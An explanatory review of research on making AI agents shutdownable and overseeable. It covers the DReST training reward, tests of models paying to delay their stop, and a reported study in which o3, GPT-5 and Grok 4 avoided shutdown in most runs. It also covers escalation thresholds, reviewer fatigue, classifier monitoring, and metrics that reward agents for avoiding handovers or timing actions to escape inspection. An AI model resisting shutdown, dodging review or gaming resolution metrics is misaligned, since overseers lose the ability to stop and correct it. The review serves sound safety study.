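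The argument requires that resisting shutdown use some of the agent's resources, such as time, energy or computing power. Thornley expects this to be true in almost all situations. One exception is that an agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. This would be unlikely to matter if there were several separate ways to stop the agent.

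A harder exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and reaches step 2. Under the stronger rule, it would then resist, because 10 is more than the 4 it expects otherwise. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises its chance of reaching step 2 only from 10% to 10.01%. This reply depends on how the agent interprets its own survival, which nobody has tested.

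### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary rewards don't teach an agent to choose at random, because a standard Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function that does, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times, without being able to tell which repetition it is in or remember the lengths it chose before. In repetition i, a result worth c earns

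reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier repetitions in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the best total result possible at the chosen length. The exponent compares a with (i − 1)/k, the number of times the agent would have chosen that length if it had divided its choices evenly. The reward shrinks if the agent has chosen the length more often than that and grows if it has chosen it less often. This discount is separate from the discount factor γ.

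Suppose the support agent can work a short shift, in which it can resolve at most 2 tickets, or extend it to a long one, in which it can resolve at most 4. Dividing by m puts the shifts on an equal footing, so 2 tickets in a short shift and 4 in a long one both count as 1, while 2 in a long shift count as 0.5. With λ = 0.9, an agent that works four short shifts in a row and resolves every ticket earns

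0.9⁰ + 0.9^0.5 + 0.9¹ + 0.9^1.5 = 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 3.70

The same calculation for other policies gives these expected totals:

| Policy over four repetitions | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always the same length, every ticket resolved | 3.70 |
| One length 80% of the time, every ticket resolved | 3.90 |
| Each length 50% of the time, every ticket resolved | 4.01 |
| Each length 50% of the time, half the tickets resolved | 2.00 |

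The advantage grows with repetition. Over 32 shifts, the even split earns 32.7, compared with 15.9 for always choosing the same length.

Strictly alternating between short and long shifts would earn slightly more, 4.11 over four shifts, but the agent would need to know the length of the previous shift, so the training hides that information. Within a shift of either length, c/m is multiplied by a positive factor that depends only on the lengths chosen, so better work always earns more. Thornley and colleagues proved that, with more than one repetition, every policy that maximises the expected total chooses evenly among the lengths and performs as well as possible at each.

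### Results in gridworlds

Two scores measure how close an agent comes to this policy:

neutrality = −sum over lengths l of P(l) × log₂ P(l)

usefulness = sum over lengths l of P(l) × (average result at length l) / (best possible average at length l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one, 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 1 for an even split. Usefulness is 1 if the agent does as well as possible in the time it chooses.

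Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. A run ended after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness.

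Designers often won't know m, the best possible result at each length. Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving m out of the formula and changing the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the best result at one length was between a tenth and ten times the best result at the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

These agents learned a table of actions for a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 whose designs the networks had not seen. They used two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents with each combination of algorithm and reward.

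| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time and the other about 21%, so these agents still noticeably favoured one length. The ordinary agents were more useful on the grids they had trained on but less useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomness kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

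### Results with language models

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applied DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a good and a bad result at each of two lengths. After training, both models chose the two good results almost equally often, and they scored at least 0.998 for both neutrality and usefulness on new tasks.

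The more important test offered the models a chance to pay for a later stop, which they had never seen in training. In one question, a model is drafting a mayor's speech:

| Option | Score if stopped early | Score if stopped late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stop alone | 4 (60% likely) | 9 (40% likely) | 6.0 |
| Spend time on delaying it | 3 (30% likely) | 8 (70% likely) | 6.5 |

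A neutral agent would not pay to influence when it is stopped. Across 500 questions that offered this choice, training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

How well this works depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always gives the most likely one, it almost never gives something up to delay its stop. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, as deployed models often do, Qwen still does so about three times in ten. An agent that gets many chances to delay its stop would therefore probably take at least one of them.

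In further questions about what the models had learned, Qwen mostly behaved as the theory predicts, and favoured changing the stopping time when this improved the score at every length. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned partly to avoid any option that affects the stop. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, DReST reduced how often the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%, which is about what random answers would give with only two options. All these tests used multiple-choice questions about imagined stops, so they show little about how an agent would behave if it could delay a real stop in the middle of a long task.

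### What neutrality costs

Usefulness measures performance relative to the length the agent chose, so it leaves out anything lost by choosing a short run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run yields a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent collects 4, while a neutral one, which chooses each length half the time, averages 3. If the long run's coin is worth 100 instead, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral one averages 51, yet both have a perfect usefulness score.

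Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off keeping the money they owe in tax, whether or not they go to jail for evasion. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character asks a driver for 10 dollars to protect a parked car. Refusing saves 10 dollars whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, but it is a mistake because the driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. A neutral agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

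That answers the objection about bad reasoning but not the one about lost performance, because the agent's user may well prefer a longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, which they plan to test. A company could avoid some of the loss by deciding for itself when to give a run more time.

Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may stop on request, either because it gives weight to people's wishes or because it takes the request as a sign that continuing would do harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably produce such an agent, since Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has not done so.

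The experimental evidence on whether models resist being shut down is mixed. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the resistance, at least in these 2025 models and on a harmless task.

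### Stopping when told and stopping eventually

An agent can be neutral about when it stops and still be slow to obey. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stricter property, shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- Obedience: if the person asks for a stop, the agent stops with probability 1, along with any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for a stop whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
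- Caution: stopping the agent never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline of zero.

They prove that such an agent has an expected value of at least zero for the person. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent is therefore at least as good overall as one that always stops, which has a value of at least zero because of caution.

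Their model contains a single stop request, but they note that it can be applied separately at each step of a longer run. Under that approach, a support agent that receives a stop request on Monday but works through its queue and stops on Thursday fails the obedience test on Monday. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a broader framework that covers agents that eventually shut down, so it would include this one.

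A neutral agent can still prefer to ignore a stop request when obeying takes effort. Suppose that obeying means writing handover notes, which reduces the agent's reward by 1, and that ignoring the request makes an early stop less likely. A neutral agent ignores the request because doing so gives a better result for any given length of run. A penalty of 2 for ignoring requests would make obeying better at every length instead. An ordinary agent that could also gain 20 days of reward at 1 a day by ignoring the request would need a penalty of more than 21 to make it obey. Thornley makes a similar point that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting can be enough to stop a neutral agent from doing so.

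An agent also needs more than neutrality to be vigilant and cautious. A neutral agent won't spend effort hiding a fault to avoid being stopped, but it has no reason to spend effort reporting the fault either. If it is halfway through moving customer records, stopping at once could do more damage than finishing. Obeying a stop immediately is safe only if the agent keeps its work in a state that it can leave at any moment.

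A reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that an agent that is neutral about when it is stopped might still create other agents to carry on its work. The reply adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide its attempts to create other agents.

### Corrections that do not end the run

Neutrality about length does not cover corrections that change an agent while it keeps running. Suppose a company can retrain its support agent on day 5 or day 25 of a thirty-day run. The run lasts thirty days either way, so the agent may prefer the later date and give something up to get it. Thornley limits the proposal to shutdown and leaves out modification.

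A company could instead stop the agent before retraining it. Carey and Everitt likewise focus on shutdown partly because a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. But stopping the agent first works only if the history ends when it stops. If training counts the restarted agent's rewards as part of the same run, the retraining again falls inside a history, and the agent can have preferences about when the retraining happens.

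Thornley mentions that similar conditions could apply wherever an agent should have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. For a ticket queue, a designer could group histories by review date and reduce the reward whenever the agent chose the same date too often. Nobody appears to have tested this. Going by the formula, if a ticket can go to review tomorrow, next week or never, the best policy under DReST chooses each a third of the time, so a third of the tickets would never be reviewed. The designer could not score those tickets, and so could not calculate their reward. Neutrality about review dates therefore makes sense only if the agent cannot choose "never".

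## When language-model agents ask people, and how well people answer

An agent that decides when to ask for approval also decides which of its actions a person can review and stop beforehand. Asking about every action saves the user little work, and never asking makes the approval step useless, so the designer needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive such a rule from two costs. If the agent asks, a person spends time on the decision, which costs c. If the agent acts and turns out to be wrong, the error costs e, which is more than c. A correct action costs nothing. When the agent has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × e on average, so the agent should ask whenever

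p < 1 − c/e

If a question carries a penalty of 1 and an error carries a penalty of 4, an agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure. A support agent that is 90% sure a refund is correct should issue it, because the average penalty for acting is 0.4. At 60%, the average penalty for acting is 1.6, so the agent should ask.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points acts whenever the true chance is above 65%. DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of this bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

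### Errors that cost the agent less than they cost the company

In this model, a person bears the burden of both questions and errors. A trained agent responds to the burdens reflected in its reward, which can differ from the real ones because a question interrupts someone immediately, whereas an error may be discovered late or never.

Suppose the reward counts the full cost of every question but gives errors a weight q between 0 and 1, either because discounting shrinks late penalties or because some errors never reach the training process. DiSorbo and Ju do not consider this case, but their reasoning extends to it. Acting now reduces the agent's reward by q × (1 − p) × e on average, so asking gives the higher reward only when

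p < 1 − c/(q × e)

With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold falls quickly:

| Weight of an error (q) | Threshold for asking | Best choice for an agent that is 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Ask |
| 0.8 | 69% | Ask |
| 0.5 | 50% | Act |
| 0.25 | 0 | Act |

At q = 0.25, an error reduces the reward no more than a question does, so the agent gains nothing by asking, even when it is certain to be wrong. At q = 0.5, the agent acts whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%, although the company would prefer that it ask. Each time it acts with a 60% chance of being right, the company loses 0.6 more on average than if it had asked.

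The threshold depends on the ratio of the two penalties. If the reward also gave questions a weight of q, the weights would cancel and the threshold would return to 75%. The incentive arises because the agent receives the penalty for questions promptly and reliably, but receives the penalty for errors late or only sometimes.

### When the helper can be wrong too

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through. The larger model gives the right answer with probability r. If the small model has finished its work and only has to decide whether to use its own answer, it should hand over when

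p < r − c/e

If asking carries a penalty of 1 and a mistake carries a penalty of 4, an agent does better by asking when its confidence is below 65%, provided the reviewer is right 90% of the time. If the reviewer is right only half the time, that threshold falls to 25%. It is therefore reasonable for an agent to ask a less reliable reviewer less often, even if the agent has no interest in avoiding review.

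Shaikh also considers when to hand over. Handing over early saves the cost of the remaining steps, which raises the threshold. For example, if 20 steps remain and each costs 0.02, the threshold rises by 20 × 0.02 / 4, or 10 percentage points. But it can be worth waiting, because a few more steps may reveal whether the small model is on the right track. The best policy weighs both, so its threshold changes as the work goes on. Delay alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is avoiding an answer, since it may be gathering evidence before it asks.

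Shaikh's main result limits how much an imperfect estimate of p can add to the total cost. Shaikh concludes that better calibration, meaning closer agreement between how sure a model is and how often it is right, matters more than a more sophisticated rule for handing over. The most damaging case is a model that is confidently wrong, because its confidence keeps it from asking.

### How eight models decide whether to ask

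DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models behave as their rule recommends. They used records of real decisions, such as whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the outcome, then saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a person.

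Most questions came with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be. For example, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DiSorbo and Ju compared hints with different accuracies to estimate each model's "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
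| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100% would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not explain the differences. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

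These questions included no costs, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But a company for which an error costs four times as much as asking a question would want a threshold of 75%. By that standard, two of the eight models would act too often and the other six would ask too often.

To measure calibration, DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and compared each model's escalation rate with its rates at known accuracies. From this they inferred the accuracy implied by the model's behavior. The implied accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some comments.

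They then tried to bring two of the models closer to the rule. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were best for a cost ratio of 4:

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without the cost ratio, a model could match the 75% threshold only by luck, so the first and third rows are not a fair test of judgement. The second row is more informative. Qwen3.5-9B barely used the cost ratio unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its decisions about when to ask were no better.

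Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. Afterwards it made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. But when they removed the hints, the share of best decisions fell to about 84%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it was between 48% and 68%. Training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge how reliable its own predictions were, so it did the arithmetic correctly with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

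These experiments show miscalibration, not strategic avoidance of review. Acting earned the models no reward, escalating exposed them to no penalty, and most of them escalated too often for a cost ratio of 4. To test for avoidance, researchers could hold accuracy and costs fixed and vary only whether a reviewer would discover errors before or after the models received their training rewards. The tasks were also simple choices between two answers, with a clear prompt to act or escalate, whereas an agent in a long task has to recognise for itself that there is a decision to hand over.

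### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how often an agent stops to ask a question when nobody prompts it to choose whether to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

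Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, as the threshold rule would predict if the agent is less certain on harder tasks. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features may account for some of its stops.

The most common reasons for stopping were not requests for permission:

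| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
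| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

We can't tell from counts like these which questions were useful and which only postponed work. Composer, Cursor's coding model, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and those questions would fall into the same categories. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the answers changed what the agent did next. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the figures partly reflect that training.

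The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to it. In a 45-minute turn, a mistake made in the first minute may go unseen for most of an hour unless the user is watching.

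Experienced users seemed to watch the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Harder tasks could also explain some of the extra interruptions.

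Anthropic saw a similar pattern among other companies' agents that use its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where an agent would have more reason to ask. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

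All these data come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly all the Claude Code sessions involved software. They measure how often people and agents stopped the work, but not how many errors both missed.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In everyday use, people approved 97% of single actions and 61% of plans, but these rates don't measure how many errors people miss. Anthropic's later study measured this by showing every paid tester one command that nobody should approve.

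The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

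If the testers had reviewed every command after the classifier, they would have caught only six more dangerous ones and missed 110. Their review would have added very little, at least with this kind of command and this level of attention.

The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, while the classifier's stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who approved requests quickly would have reached the fiftieth sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start.

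The study's setting and sponsor also limit what we can conclude from it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a bad approval could not damage their own files. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Most importantly, Anthropic commissioned the study, makes both the agent and the classifier, and used the results to justify making automatic mode the default. A research vendor recorded the approvals, but an independent study of people working on their own projects would be stronger evidence.

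The classifier does less well on more ambiguous cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, an instruction to clean up proposed changes does not necessarily permit the agent to overwrite a project's history. A user who reads the agent's request carefully can often settle such questions better than software, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes systems.

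Data from real sessions also favour automatic mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. These data are harder to interpret, though, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Many users turn off permission requests for some or all commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some commands run without a request. If frequent requests lead people to turn them off, an agent that asks too often ends up with no review.

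### How the rate of asking changes the review

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer whose attention declines with use. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%:

reliability at request n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

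With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable at request 50 and reaches the minimum at request 65.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and actions 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 are dangerous. If it asks about every action, the reviewer's chances of catching the dangerous ones are 100%, 70%, 30%, 20% and 20% respectively, which is 2.4 of the five on average. If it asks only about the 25 actions that look riskiest, and these include four of the five dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all four. Asking a quarter as often therefore catches more dangerous actions, provided that the agent or its guard is reasonably good at recognising risk.

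The paper reports a similar calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Every action whose risk score reached a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
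|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An agent that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but escalating too many exhausts the reviewer. In this simulation, the safest share of actions to escalate is always well below 100%.

This result follows largely from the fatigue curve, which is assumed, and the paper calls for a study of real reviewers. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that reliability does fall over time, but that the curve's starting point is much too optimistic. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on, not 100%, and 5% later. That is a relative decline of more than two-thirds, steeper than for a simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25, who still has half the original reliability at request 50.

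An agent whose reward depends on approval would score better with a tired reviewer than with an alert one, so training could reinforce frequent asking just because it tires reviewers. None of these studies trained an agent under such conditions, so this is a prediction.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond a single session and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect people who supervise agents to lose both the habit of checking and the skill to check well.

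They also expect training on hurried approvals to make the problem worse. Tired reviewers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without the developer wanting it, whenever approval stands in for correct work that someone has examined. They add that an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could also choose its timing accordingly.

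One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a multi-step plan. Following such a plan takes far more attention than judging a web page. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

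In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupt agents more often than new users do, which is some evidence that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. But the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people caught the errors that mattered, and many interruptions had other causes, such as a slow agent. People who found supervision tedious may also have stopped using the product, which would leave them out of the experienced group.

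Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from other kinds of automation, studies of writing with AI, and users' own accounts. This evidence makes their argument plausible but doesn't show whether, or how quickly, people who review agents lose their skills. Measuring that would require following the same reviewers for months and testing them regularly with known errors.

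### Support agents and the resolution rate

In customer support, an agent's incentive to hand over a ticket depends heavily on how its company measures success. One common measure is the share of requests that the agent handles by itself. For example, *SiriusHelper* (2026) evaluates an assistant for users of large data systems partly by the share of its conversations that still lead to a support ticket. That share falls if the assistant gives better answers or if people give up.

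Suppose an agent scores 1 for each ticket it closes that stays closed, and 0 for each ticket that the customer reopens or the agent hands to a person. Let p be the chance that the agent's answer solves the problem, and q the chance that a customer with an unsolved problem reopens the ticket. Answering scores 1 − q × (1 − p) on average, which is never below the 0 it gets for handing the ticket over. The agent therefore has no reason to hand over any ticket, however unsure it is and however much a mistake would harm the customer.

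Cancelling the point for a reopened ticket does not fix this, because it only returns the score to 0. If a reopened ticket scored −3 instead, answering would score 1 − 4q × (1 − p) on average, and the agent would gain by handing over whenever p < 1 − 1/(4q). This is the extended threshold given earlier in this section, with costs of 1 and 4. The threshold would be 75% if every dissatisfied customer came back, but 0 again if only a quarter did.

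Commercial definitions of a resolution have some of these features. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its support agent, Fin. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) explains that a resolution counts as "assumed" when a customer leaves after an answer without requesting more help. This includes customers who leave because the answer frustrated them. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but it pays no penalty.

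Under the same rules, however, Intercom charges nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. Intercom therefore gains nothing when a conversation ends on a question, whereas Composer could avoid a penalty by asking one. But Sher describes a case in which a customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect more information first, and the customer stops responding. Intercom counts this as resolved and charges for it.

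Cancelling charges only when a customer returns to the same conversation misses customers who come back some other way, such as by phone. A user of Intercom's forum, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), asked how companies measure these returns. Another user, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), requested a measure of how often customers come back after an assumed resolution, and Intercom has marked the request as released. These posts show that Intercom's customers have noticed the problem, but don't estimate its size.

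Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of successful resolution. A "contained" resolution is a request that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution also has signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, but since May 2026 its main resolution rate has included both. If 40 out of 100 conversations are verified and another 20 are only contained, the change would raise the reported rate from 40% to 60% even though the agent had not improved.

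These rules give the seller an incentive, but it applies to the model only if the seller trains the model on resolution counts or uses them to choose between versions. Sellers also have reasons to keep customers happy, since a company whose problems keep coming back may cancel its contract.

### A field experiment at Alibaba

The best evidence on what happens after a deployed agent closes a request comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on standard requests while handling other chats themselves. The rest handled all their chats without the agent.

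A worker could take over from the agent at any time. Monitoring software also forced a handover when a request was beyond the agent's abilities or when the customer seemed frustrated. Customers could rate each chat as soon as it ended, and the researchers recorded whether customers contacted the company again about the same problem within seven days. The experiment can therefore show whether early feedback (the rating) agrees with late feedback (the repeat contact).

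On standard requests, ratings for workers with the agent fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale relative to workers without it. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95% range from a decrease of about 0.6 points to an increase of about 5.2, so a moderate increase in unsolved problems remains possible. The increase was significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

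They also matched each chat that the agent began with a similar one that a person handled from the start. The table gives the differences:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Number of chats | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| The software forced a handover for a technical problem | 4,879 | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
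| A worker chose to take over | 1,362 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The software forced a handover after detecting frustration | 954 | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

When the agent finished alone, customers gave much lower ratings but were no more likely to come back, so early feedback was harsher than late feedback. The opposite happened in the simulated booking service, where customers gave good ratings before they could find out that their booking had failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's communication style more than its solutions.

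The equal rate of repeat contact does not prove that the agent solved as many problems as people did. Chats that needed no handover were probably easier than average, while the matched chats included some that turned out to be hard. Customers may also have given up or solved the problem some other way. Repeat contact followed 43% of all chats in the study, the great majority of which people handled without an agent, so many problems remain after a chat closes, whether a person or the agent handled it.

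Handovers after frustration came late in the chat and went worst. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these handovers, compared with 10.0 after technical ones, and did less to seek information and offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a conversation seemed beyond repair. If so, the timing of an escalation affects how hard the person tries, as well as how much harm has already occurred.

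However, the experiment did not randomize the timing of handovers. The software selected these chats because the customer had become frustrated, and the matched chats were not selected this way. Some of the frustrated customers would probably have been hard for anyone to help, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from a late handover. The better results when workers chose to step in have a similar weakness, because workers may have picked the chats they thought they could save.

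The agent also freed some of its supervisors' attention. On chats they handled themselves, workers with the agent switched to other conversations less often, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Standard requests made up only about 6% of all chats, so the supervisors had few of the agent's conversations to watch. A company that gave the agent a much larger share of the work could see the opposite effect.

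Wang and colleagues do not report that the agent's training rewarded closing chats, and they did not study whether it learned to close them early. A company could test for this by comparing versions of an agent trained on different definitions of a resolution, such as three days of silence or seven days without repeat contact on any channel.

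## How people and firms respond to inspections and targets they can anticipate

People have long been able to influence when someone checks their work, and economists have measured how they respond when real money is at stake. A trial with fish vendors in Chile tested inspections on known and unknown schedules, and a study of English hospitals measured what staff did as a deadline approached. Such evidence is still scarce for AI agents.

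### A fishing ban in Chilean markets

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces, but many vendors sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial run with the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, during the 2015 ban.

The vendors work in circuits, groups that move together between several outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspections. Inspectors visited some of these circuits on a fixed schedule, such as every Tuesday at ten, and others on days that changed from week to week. Separately, the researchers varied whether a circuit had one visit a week or two. Inspectors took the fish from vendors they caught and fined them $200, about two weeks' earnings.

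To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 people posing as ordinary customers to try to buy hake. These shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and did not know which markets were due for inspections. Sernapesca's inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. An agency that relied on its own inspection records would have greatly underestimated the problem.

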